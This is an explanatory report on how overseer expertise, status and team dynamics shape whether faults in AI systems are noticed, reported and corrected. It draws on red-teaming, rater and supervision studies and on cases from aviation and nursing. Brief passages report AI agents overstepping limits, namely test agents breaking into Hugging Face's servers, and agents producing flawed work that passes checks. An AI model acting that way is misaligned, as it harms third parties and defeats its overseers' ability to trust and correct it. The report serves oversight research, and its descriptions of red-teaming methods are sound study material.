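# How team composition and status differences affect what human oversight of AI systems catches

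## Who oversees AI systems, and the steps from noticing a fault to correcting it

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check how the system behaves and can correct or stop it. These people differ in what they know, how much their colleagues respect them, and what they may decide on their own. Those differences affect which faults they notice, whether they speak up, whether colleagues believe the warning, and whether anyone changes the system.

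Definitions of human oversight vary a little. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe it as supervision by "at least one natural person", who typically has the authority to influence what the system does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that an organisation must deliberately assign the task to particular people and train them for it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses a distinction from the researchers Baum and Laux between a human *in* the loop, without whom the process produces no output, and a human *on* the loop, who stands outside the process and can prevent, change or override its output. On this view, only a human on the loop provides oversight, and someone who approves every output out of habit provides none.

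### What overseers do, and who they are

The simplest form of oversight is rating outputs one at a time. In the three-month study behind *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, tutors read records of students' chats with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. In red teaming, testers try to provoke failures with hostile or misleading prompts before ordinary users run into them. In release review, managers or a board decide whether a product may be released. Monitoring continues once people are using the product, and incident response begins when something goes wrong. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that organisations using AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, should decide in advance what counts as an incident and who may halt an agent or demand an independent review.

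*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) names two usual kinds of overseer. Domain experts, such as physicians or security engineers, know the field where the system is used. Oversight experts are trained to detect AI failures. Safety researchers, who study how AI systems fail or misbehave in any field, are close to oversight experts. Engineers, paid raters, managers and board members also take part, as do outside evaluators, who assess a developer's systems but don't work for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that with consumer chatbots, much of the job falls to users, whom providers advise to check important answers.

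Real teams mix these roles. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked close to it. They included in-house and contract testers, engineers who did red teaming on top of another job, university researchers, a product manager and a crisis management expert. More than half had under a year of experience. Testing often came after developers had built the product and just before its public release, which is late for changing the design.

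Gaube and colleagues divide oversight of AI systems into layers, using a hospital as one of their examples. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing real-time oversight. A system designer who watches for declining accuracy over many patients, and eventually retrains the model, is doing systemic oversight. An officer who uses patient reports to enforce legal or contractual duties is doing compliance oversight. Several people may have to act on the same fault. For example, the radiologist overrides the output, a clinical safety officer sees that the error keeps recurring, and a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions.

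### Expertise, status and authority

Expertise is knowledge that helps a person judge the system or its outputs. Status is the respect a person has in a group, whether or not it reflects competence. Authority is the formal right to make decisions, such as blocking a release or stopping a run.

In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the people who understand an AI system may not be the ones with authority. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) relays a 2022 report by the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England on the specialists who bring data and AI skills into hospitals. The NHS had trouble keeping them, partly because its pay scale put them at "administrative/clerical" level. Few held senior posts, and they had no representation in high-level decision-making. Such a specialist may understand better than anyone else on the ward how a diagnostic model goes wrong,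 while the consultant, the senior doctor formally responsible for a patient, has the status and authority but may know little about the model. Pay grade is only a rough sign of status, though, and the 2022 finding concerns staff retention, so it doesn't measure how many faults go uncorrected for this reason.

Morgan and colleagues use the case in a wider argument about teams. They borrow a framework from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who identified seven kinds of rules, many of them unwritten, for how people in an institution deal with each other. For example, position rules determine who holds which role, information rules determine who learns what, aggregation rules determine how several views become one decision, and payoff rules determine who gains or suffers by it. Morgan and colleagues apply the framework to clinical care in England and Wales, and describe oversight as something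 that teams of professionals often do together, which they call "team in the loop". For instance, a consultant questions a junior doctor about the reasons for a treatment, or specialists from several disciplines meet to agree a plan. They worked mainly from published literature and offer the hospital as an illustration, so the analysis makes a good case for looking at teams but does not test how well teams catch AI faults.

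Policy tends to be written with one overseer in mind. Recital 73 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to guiding "a natural person to whom human oversight has been assigned". The operative rules, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, include the power to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. They specify how many people are needed only for certain biometric identification systems, where at least two competent people with the necessary authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even this rule provides for two separate checks rather than a team whose members argue with, defer to or report to one another.

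People can also end up with responsibility but no authority. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents may become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures that others shaped and that they had little power to prevent.

### Notice, voice, acceptance, action

Correcting a fault takes four steps, and the process can fail at any of them. Someone has to *notice* the fault and then tell others about it (*voice*). The others have to believe the objection and think it worth acting on (*acceptance*). Finally, someone has to take *action* that corrects the fault.

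Noticing a fault can require checking an AI system's steps as well as its result. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group, and by chance its numbers fell within the permitted margin. The scientists found the fault when they reviewed the agent's steps, and would have missed it if they had checked only the output.

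Speaking up is risky for some members of a team. Morgan and colleagues note that junior doctors' training and promotion depend partly on what senior colleagues think of them. Harsh questioning from seniors can also make juniors reluctant to query a senior's decision.

A contract tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues described how leaders responded at the acceptance step. His team had got a system to produce fabricated reports of weather disasters. The leaders saw the reports and at first thought they might work as social media promotion, but later they became furious and ordered the team to stop its test attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the defenders whom a red team tests. This is one man's account, and he does not say whether anyone repaired the system.

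Correcting a fault requires an organisation that can follow up on the finding. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) lists the steps: track the problem, rank it by risk, put a remedy in place, and check that the remedy has not caused new problems. It argues that red teaming without this process is done for show.

Existing frameworks cover noticing and correcting a fault better than the steps in between. Gaube and colleagues describe a loop in which overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene, and they allow for one overseer to raise a flag with another layer. Sterz and colleagues require four things of an effective overseer: power to affect the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An overseer needs the knowledge to notice a fault and the power to act on it. If somebody else has to make the correction, the person who sees the fault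 must also speak up, and others must accept the report. Sterz and colleagues touch on this when they warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which others ignore the overseer's actions by default, and an expert's option to report a fault is also a pseudo-option if nobody heeds the expert.

### A worked example

One person's chance of getting a given fault corrected is the product *d·v·a·x*, where *d* is the chance that the person notices the fault, *v* is the chance that they voice it, *a* is the chance that others accept the objection, and *x* is the chance that action then corrects the fault. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

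For a team, it is easiest to start from failure. One member fails with probability 1 − *d·v·a·x*. If the members succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these terms, and the team's chance of correcting the fault is

1 − ∏(1 − *d·v·a·x*),

where the symbol ∏ means multiplying over all members.

In a hypothetical team of three, the domain expert is the best at spotting faults but often keeps quiet and often fails to persuade the others. The safety researcher spots half as many faults as the expert but readily speaks up. The team lead rarely notices a fault but can get one corrected without anyone else's agreement.

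| Member | Notice (*d*) | Voice (*v*) | Acceptance (*a*) | Action (*x*) | Fault corrected (*d·v·a·x*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Safety researcher | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Team lead | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

All three miss the fault with probability 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.25, so at least one person notices it in about 75% of cases. All three fail to get it corrected with probability 0.88 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.67, so the team corrects it in about 33% of cases. In the remaining 42%, at least one person noticed the fault but it went uncorrected.

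The lead notices a sixth as many faults as the domain expert but gets nearly as many corrected. If the manager hires a second domain expert just like the first, someone notices 90% of faults, but the team corrects only 41%. If the team instead stays at three and the original expert always speaks up and always persuades, the team still notices 75% of faults, and correction rises to 60%. These figures are made up and don't measure how large such effects are in real teams, but they show that a team can add expertise and still correct few more faults if objections go unspoken or fail to persuade.

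### What the independence assumption hides

In practice, colleagues' successes and failures are correlated, because people may share training, a dashboard or a blind spot, and some faults are hard for everybody. If half of all faults are obvious and half subtle, the expert might notice 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, the researcher 50% and 10%, and the lead 20% and none. Each person's average is the same as before, but the chance that at least one of them notices a fault falls to 67%. The team corrects 31% of faults overall and 11% of the subtle ones. More generally, given the individual chances in the table, the team could correct anywhere from 15% of faults, if the members' successes overlap completely, to 37%, if they never overlap.

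The later steps are linked too. If the expert and the researcher both take their objections to the same lead, a lead who is tired or under pressure to ship may reject both. One person's presence can also change what another does. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that having two formally designated overseers created a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which each may leave the job to the other. Conversation can help as well, but the formula doesn't account for it. If a fault shows only when two people combine their separate facts, each has a *d* of zero alone, so the formula gives the team a *d* of zero too.

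The formula also doesn't count false alarms, which are objections to something that has no fault. A team that objected to every output and always got its way would score 100%. How much harm false alarms do depends partly on the rule for who may stop a system.

There is little direct evidence on AI oversight teams, and much of the writing consists of frameworks and legal analysis. Ren and colleagues rely on interviews with red teamers, and Passi and Singh on fieldwork with a laboratory team that tests agents. Neither study includes a count of the faults that a team noticed but did not correct. There is more evidence from aviation, medicine, peer review and group experiments on how rank and expertise affect what people say and whom they believe. The effects may differ in size for AI oversight teams, because flight crews and surgical teams usually agree on what they are trying to prevent, while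 the red teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were trying to protect.

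## What different kinds of overseers notice

A team's coverage is the share of faults that at least one member notices. It depends on how many faults each member notices and how much their misses overlap. Two reviewers who each notice 50% of faults will together notice 75% if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they miss the same faults.

Many pairs of reviewers will fall between independent and identical in which faults they detect. If each reviewer detects half of all faults, the pair detects a fraction 0.75 − 0.25ρ of them, where ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' detections (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical). At a correlation of 0.5, the pair detects 62.5%.

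A new team member improves coverage only by detecting faults that everyone else misses. If the first reviewer detects 50% of faults, a second who detects only 20%, all of them among those the first misses, raises coverage to 70%. A second reviewer who detects the same 50% as the first adds nothing, despite detecting more faults overall. This is the main argument for mixed teams, but it holds only if members miss different faults, and different job titles don't guarantee that. Most of the direct evidence is about people who checked AI outputs separately, so any conclusion about teams is inferred from how individuals differ.

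### Programmers who supervise a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people with different levels of skill supervise an AI agent that writes code. The 36 participants each did six short Python tasks. In each task, they asked the agent to write a function, ran some automatic checks, and submitted the code once it had passed and they were satisfied with it. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a blatant defect that made the checks fail and was pointed out in a comment. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a less obvious requirement but still passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

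Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Beginners resolved 16.7% of theirs, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at resolving defects than people who seldom did.

The groups were small, with 6 beginners, 23 intermediates and 7 advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. The percentages are shares of defects, not of people. Each person had two silent defects, so the beginners' figure amounts to about two out of twelve, and one more success would have raised it to 25%. The overall trend is narrowly statistically significant (rank correlation 0.34, *p* = 0.041). Programming skill probably helped, but the size of the gaps is unreliable.

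Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so lack of effort alone doesn't explain the missed defects. In 23 cases, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to review its own work. In 40 cases, participants tested something specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of those 35, they didn't see what the evidence meant, and in four more they saw the defect but didn't fix it.

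In one task, choosing a useful test required a person to think about how the agent's code might be wrong. The agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund could expose this error, because the balance should have come to zero, but a test with a cancelled charge could not, even though it looked sensible.

Participants rarely knew what they had missed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 failures, so a manager could not have found the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were.

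The study also gives a rough idea of how much reviewers' misses might overlap. Participants resolved 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest task. Suppose two typical participants had reviewed both tasks separately, and either could get a defect fixed. Each would resolve an average of 41.5% across the two tasks, so the pair would resolve 66% if all defects were equally hard. At the actual rates for each task, the pair would resolve 94% of the billing defects and 15% of the hard ones, or about 55% on average. The second programmer would help more with the billing defects, which the first would probably have resolved alone, than with the hard ones.

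Colleagues who have all just watched an agent succeed may relax at the same time, which would give them another shared blind spot. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

### Domain experts who regrade instead of overseeing

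Knowledge of a field helps people judge an output, but overseers also have to decide which outputs to look at. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading, in two groups of computer scientists and two of psychologists. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants still began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the system's.

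They soon found this inefficient and frustrating. One psychologist knew the job was to oversee the system, but said, "I reverted to old habits of grading exams." The computer scientists did the same, so at first the two groups worked in the same way.

Participants later suggested checking answers with zero or full marks and unusual answers, where they expected the system to do worse. Two members of one computer science group looked for opposite errors. One concentrated on answers with full marks, which can reveal undeserved marks, while the other looked for students the system might have failed unfairly. Each would miss most of the errors the other was looking for, so these two people with similar training could complement each other better than two people from different fields who both start at the top of the pile.

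The workshops were meant to design a better interface, and twelve people are too few to show how common the habit of regrading is. But the workshops do suggest that domain experts need some preparation for oversight, including knowledge of where the system tends to fail. One of the psychologists thought more information about the system would have made the switch to overseeing easier.

### Call workers with their own view of the case

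In an older study, domain experts did better, but under conditions that many overseers of AI don't have. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. From August 2016, a statistical tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. A glitch fed the tool some wrong inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

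Workers compensated for many scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% if it was not. The outcomes suggest that they had good reasons. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families in this band whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

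When scores were too high, however, workers clearly discounted them only in the highest band. The tool also flagged some high-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the flag. Workers sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. Some of these families may have needed a visit for other reasons, but workers did not reliably recognize the mistaken flags.

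De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers could hear the call and look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Because they had another source of information, they would not necessarily miss the same things as the tool. An overseer who sees only an AI system's summary of a case lacks this protection. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the researchers studied past events and could not vary the workers' training or access to information.

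The workers corrected individual cases but apparently didn't discover the glitch behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that the display could also have backfired by persuading them that they didn't need to open the records. The case dates from 2016 and 2017 and involved a simple score, so it is better evidence about the value of independent information than about how well people oversee today's AI systems.

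### Who rates the outputs

Unlike a programming defect, the offensiveness of a chatbot's answer depends partly on who reads it, so researchers have studied the backgrounds of the people who rate AI outputs for safety.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains a large and varied group's ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings of the 104 who had worked carefully. A company expert in trust and safety also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label.

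The crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority verdict was "safe". The reverse happened on 4%. A crowd can evidently miss a good deal that specialists flag, but the experts also set the guidelines for raters, so part of the gap may come from experts applying a stricter standard rather than noticing more. A majority verdict also hides the flags of outvoted raters, so it can understate what individual raters noticed.

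Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) found in *Whose View of Safety?* that specialists also have blind spots when they judge AI-generated images. Their DIVE dataset has 1,000 prompt-image pairs, each rated for harm by 20 to 30 people from a pool of 637. The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Five raters with training in safety policy had already judged the same images.

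Compared with the varied raters, the policy raters missed few violent or sexually explicit images but many biased ones. Two automatic safety classifiers also missed many biased images. All three called 307 of the 450 pairs in the bias category safe, so a company that added these classifiers to its policy team might catch little more bias. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they can't tell whether training or life experience explains the difference.

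They also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that only the group's panel was likely to call unsafe. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 biased images that the others passed, or about 6% of the biased images. White panels missed 17 that a panel of non-White raters flagged. The researchers had chosen images that divided the policy raters, so the gaps would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample.

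A person's background only roughly predicts what they will notice. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen White rater, and the figure for women compared with men was 55%. If the groups rated alike, both figures would be 50%, leaving ties aside. Overall agreement among raters was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A team that recruits one person from each group therefore can't count on that person to notice what the group tends to notice.

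Asking a language model to stand in for the missing raters did not work well either. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small model to answer as a member of a given group, its scores correlated only weakly with those of real members (about 0.23). Without that instruction, the correlation was close to zero. A larger and newer model might do better.

### Who attacks the system

Red teamers have to produce failures before anyone can rate them. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) studied the two jobs separately. Of the 313 participants, 225 attacked a language model, producing 8,360 conversations, and 286 rated the results. Many did both. In the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, only some of the attackers and raters belonged to the targeted group.

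Raters who belonged to the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Attackers from the targeted group were not significantly more successful than outsiders. This suggests that a team that has only a few people with the relevant background should prioritize having them judge outputs over having them write attacks.

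The raters differed in what they flagged as well as how much. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Raters outside the group seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's hateful statement. These patterns come from reading a sample of the raters' explanations, not from a count, but differences like these make a mixed panel useful because each group flags some things the other lets pass.

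Instructions also affected what red teamers covered. Weidinger and colleagues gave each attacker a rule to break and, where relevant, a demographic group to target. As the researchers intended, the most common themes in the conversations were gender stereotypes and racial bias. They compared these results with two earlier exercises that gave red teamers more choice. Attackers in one concentrated on crime and other malicious uses, while those in the other spent much of their effort on passwords and personal data. A varied team may still leave gaps if everyone chooses the easiest or most familiar target. Weidinger and colleagues warn, however, that narrow instructions can stop specialists from using what they know.

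Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a multinational red-teaming exercise with the non-profit Humane Intelligence in late 2024, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. The government published the full report in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore published the AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report 2025*. In the in-person part, 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, tested four language models for cultural bias in English and in a regional language. More than 300 people from seven countries took part online.

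Before testing began, the experts from each country decided which biases mattered most there. India's experts added caste, and South Korea's added physical appearance. A team from elsewhere might not have thought to test for either.

In half a day, the in-person participants recorded 1,335 cases in which a model produced a biased answer. They were playing ordinary users, not attackers, and 86.1% of the successful attempts took a single prompt. Flattering prompts, such as asking which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked especially well. Like the "positive" stereotypes in Weidinger and colleagues' study, this bias is easy to overlook for people it doesn't concern.

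Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes, though IMDA cautions that participants' language skills affected this share. A red team that worked only in English would have missed these conversations, but some of the same biases might have appeared in English. The exercise had no comparison team without local knowledge, so it can't show how much the experts' backgrounds added. A 2026 edition of IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* had over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries and focused on a different risk, data leaks from AI applications.

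### When experts disagree

Experts who examine the same output often reach different verdicts. Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals rate conversations about medicine and fact-checkers rate those about public affairs, alongside raters they had matched by background. Agreement across all raters was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of these disagreements were about how to apply the rule, not about what raters had noticed. Raters could see the same harmful stereotype in a piece of fiction but differ on whether a stereotype in fiction breaks the rule. They could also agree that the model had written something harmful but differ on whether to blame the attacker who had tricked it. More expertise won't settle such cases, because the rule is unclear.

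Weidinger and colleagues asked two raters to give a verdict on a four-point scale and explain it. If the verdicts were two or more points apart, a third rater read both explanations and gave a separate judgement. The researchers kept all three ratings. This procedure helps a team distinguish a fault that one rater missed, which the other can point out, from a dispute over standards, which someone with authority has to resolve. The team must also decide how much weight to give each rater, which matters most when their competence is unequal.

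### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is a way to measure how much overseers' lack of expertise matters, and whether a tool or procedure can make up for it. The name refers to the model's position between two groups of people. The model can do a task better than the non-experts who supervise it, but experts can still judge its work. The non-experts try to get correct results from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check what the non-experts accepted.

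Researchers can express the outcome as the share of the gap that the procedure closes:

(assisted non-experts − unassisted non-experts) ÷ (experts − unassisted non-experts).

The coding study's figures illustrate how the measure would work, although the study was not a sandwiching experiment. Beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57.1%, a gap of about 40 percentage points. A new checking procedure that enabled beginners to resolve 37% would close half the gap.

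The method depends on the experts being right, but the advanced programmers in that study failed to resolve 43% of the silent defects. Dissanayake and colleagues could count these failures only because they had planted the defects. In an ordinary sandwiching test, a fault that both the non-experts and the experts miss would count as a success. Shared blind spots would therefore make the gap between the two groups look small and the oversight look better than it is. Planting faults can help protect against this, as can adding a second panel of experts with different training.

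## Why people who notice a problem may not say so

A person who notices a fault in an AI system still has to decide whether to tell anyone. The decision depends on how sure they are that something is wrong, whether they think it is their place to say so, how speaking up might harm them, and whether they think it would change anything. Low status tends to discourage people from speaking up in all four ways, but people with high status also have reasons to keep quiet.

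A flight attendant had several of these doubts before an air accident in 1989. An Air Ontario jet crashed on take-off from Dryden, Canada, because of ice on its wings, and 24 people died. Before take-off, the attendant had seen wet snow building up on the wings, but she did not call the cockpit. She felt that pilots did not welcome operational information from cabin crew, and that she had looked stupid when she told pilots about safety concerns in the past.

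### Four questions before speaking

It is often hard to be sure that an AI system has a fault. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester who sees a worrying answer may be unable to reproduce it. A junior tester may also assume that a senior engineer already knows about the problem or could explain it. This is often sensible, since senior engineers usually do know more. But confidence is a poor guide to who is right, as the overconfident programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study showed. If people speak only when they feel certain, their team will miss some correct warnings.

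Even someone who is sure there is a problem may think that reporting it is somebody else's job. A contractor who tests a model for offensive language may notice that it leaks personal data and leave it to the security team. Rank makes it easier to speak up about problems outside one's own task, because colleagues expect a team lead to comment on everything. Expertise can make people more reluctant to speak up outside their field. An eminent physician may readily challenge a model's diagnosis but hesitate to say that the software looks faulty, because a wrong guess would show how little they know about software.

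Speaking up can also be risky. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson points out in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) that people who admit an error or ask for help risk looking incompetent. They can also lose a promotion, a raise or a good assignment if they make a bad impression on the people who decide these things. Junior staff depend on more of these people, but senior staff have more reputation to lose. A chief scientist who raises a false alarm, or admits that a model they approved is unsafe, may look wrong to everyone who relies on their judgement.

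Finally, people may expect a warning to have no effect, especially if an earlier one had none. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about OpenAI from 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives. The lawmakers cite a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, but if it is accurate, colleagues who heard about the exchange had reason to doubt that another warning would help.

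A rough rule combines three of the four questions. A person speaks if

*q·r·B* > *p·C*,

where *q* is how sure they are that the fault is real, *r* is the chance they give a report of getting a real fault corrected, *B* is how much the correction matters to them, *p* is the chance they see of being punished, and *C* is how bad the punishment would be. The rule leaves out whose place it is to speak, because someone who thinks the matter belongs to a colleague may never weigh it up at all.

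Suppose correcting a certain fault is worth 100 points to an engineer, losing the job would be a loss of 1,000 points, and reporting the fault carries a 1% risk of losing the job. The expected loss from reporting is then 10 points. A senior engineer who is 60% sure of the fault and thinks a report has a 50% chance of getting it fixed expects to gain 30 points, and so reports it. A junior engineer who faces the same risk but is only 40% sure, and sees a 20% chance of success, expects to gain 8 points and keeps quiet.

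People don't do this sum in their heads, and the numbers are invented, but the rule helps explain why the steps from noticing a problem to correcting it affect one another. *r* is a person's own guess at how likely others are to accept the objection and act on it. If a team often ignores its junior members, they will learn to expect this and stop objecting. The team lead may then see few rejected warnings and conclude that the team listens well.

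### Silence among aircrew and nurses

In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) asked 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew members about past occasions when they could have spoken up. The crew members reported staying silent on half of these occasions, mainly because they feared damaging relationships, feared punishment or faced operational pressure, such as the need to keep a flight on schedule.

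First officers and pursers were silent most often, although neither is at the bottom of the hierarchy. A first officer is second in command to the captain, and a purser leads the cabin crew. This may be because both work directly with the captain and have a relationship to protect, while a junior flight attendant can take a concern to the purser first. Captains sometimes kept quiet too, and HuffPost reports that they did so to protect working relationships. A first officer's disapproval has few formal consequences for a captain, but the captain still needs the crew's cooperation for the rest of the flight.

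The figure of one half relies on crew members' memories, and they may have forgotten times they kept quiet or decided afterwards that there had been nothing worth saying. The figure also leaves out problems that nobody noticed, so it corresponds roughly to *v*, the voice step in the earlier formula. The invented domain expert also spoke up half the time, so the example was not unusually pessimistic.

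People overseeing an AI system might be more or less likely to speak up than a flight crew. Crew members share the danger, which gives them a strong reason to speak, and they have been trained in crew communication for decades, yet *Silence That May Kill* notes that the problem of silence persists. Most people who check AI outputs face no such danger and have had no such training, but they usually have more time and can put a concern in writing instead of interrupting a superior during a landing.

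*Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation*, from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, reports the results of *Silence Kills 2.0*, a survey of health-care staff. Of the staff who witnessed mistakes, 53% confronted the person directly and fully expressed their concerns. For broken rules, the figure was 47%. This is a strict standard, since a nurse who told a manager but not the person concerned would not meet it, so the similarity to the aviation figure is partly a coincidence.

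Staff who fully spoke up also reported better outcomes for patients. Both measures were self-reported, and the correlation could arise because speaking up prevents harm or because staff find it easier to speak up in hospitals that already give good care.

### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is the shared belief that raising a problem will not be punished or ridiculed. A group can be close or friendly without it, and Edmondson notes that members of a close-knit group can be less willing to disagree with one another.

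Her interest in the subject grew out of an earlier study of how hospital teams handled medication errors. A nurse in one team said that, because the drugs were so toxic, "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake. A nurse in another team at the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" The two nurses worked under the same formal rules but expected very different reactions to reporting a mistake.

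For the 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 sales, management, production and product development teams at an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. Members said how far they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." They also rated how often their team did things that help it learn, which Edmondson called learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. Separately, managers who received a team's work but didn't belong to the team rated its learning behaviour and performance.

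Teams with higher psychological safety reported much more learning behaviour (a correlation of 0.80). This figure probably overstates the link, because the same people answered both sets of questions, and someone who likes their team may give it high marks for everything. When the outside managers rated learning behaviour instead, the correlation was 0.60. Even that may be somewhat high, because the managers' ratings of learning and performance were so closely correlated (0.81) that some managers may have been recording a general impression of the team.

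Psychological safety also correlated with the managers' ratings of performance, at 0.47. Edmondson argues that safety leads to learning behaviour, which improves performance. Her figures fit this, since safety no longer predicted performance once she took learning behaviour into account. But she measured everything at about the same time and did not change anything in the teams, so the study can't show what caused what. Teams may come to feel safe because they have already discussed errors without anyone getting hurt. A capable leader could also produce both safety and learning.

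Edmondson also tested whether people speak up when they think it will do some good. She expected members to reveal errors if they believed that the team would not reject them and could use the information. She measured the second belief by asking whether members thought the team could achieve its goals. Once she accounted for psychological safety, this belief added nothing to the prediction of learning behaviour in members' own ratings, but it made a modest difference in outside managers' ratings. The scale for this belief was less reliable than the one for safety, which would tend to hide some of its effect. The study therefore provides clearer evidence that fear matters than that futility does, but it doesn't rule out futility.

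Members of the same team gave fairly similar answers about safety. The correlation within teams was 0.39, where 0 would mean that teammates agreed no more than people from different teams. A company-wide survey at an AI developer could therefore give a reassuring average while the staff of one important team kept their concerns to themselves. An executive would need results for each team to find that team, and small teams would need some protection against managers guessing who gave which answers.

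Teams also tended to feel safer when their leaders coached and supported them (a correlation of 0.63). In one management team, a member said that people tried to work out what the leader wanted to hear before saying what they thought. But the company's help desk team remained full of conflict even though its leader reportedly tried to coach its members.

The study is better evidence about team atmosphere than about rank, because Edmondson didn't compare high-status and low-status members of the same team. Learning behaviour also covers much more than warning colleagues about a fault. A correlation from a furniture company is a poor basis for estimating how many AI faults go unreported. The more modest conclusion, that people with similar jobs in the same company can differ greatly in what they feel able to say, is easier to apply to AI teams.

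### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI drew public attention to whether its safety researchers could speak freely. OpenAI dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the company's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and examined the break-in from outside.

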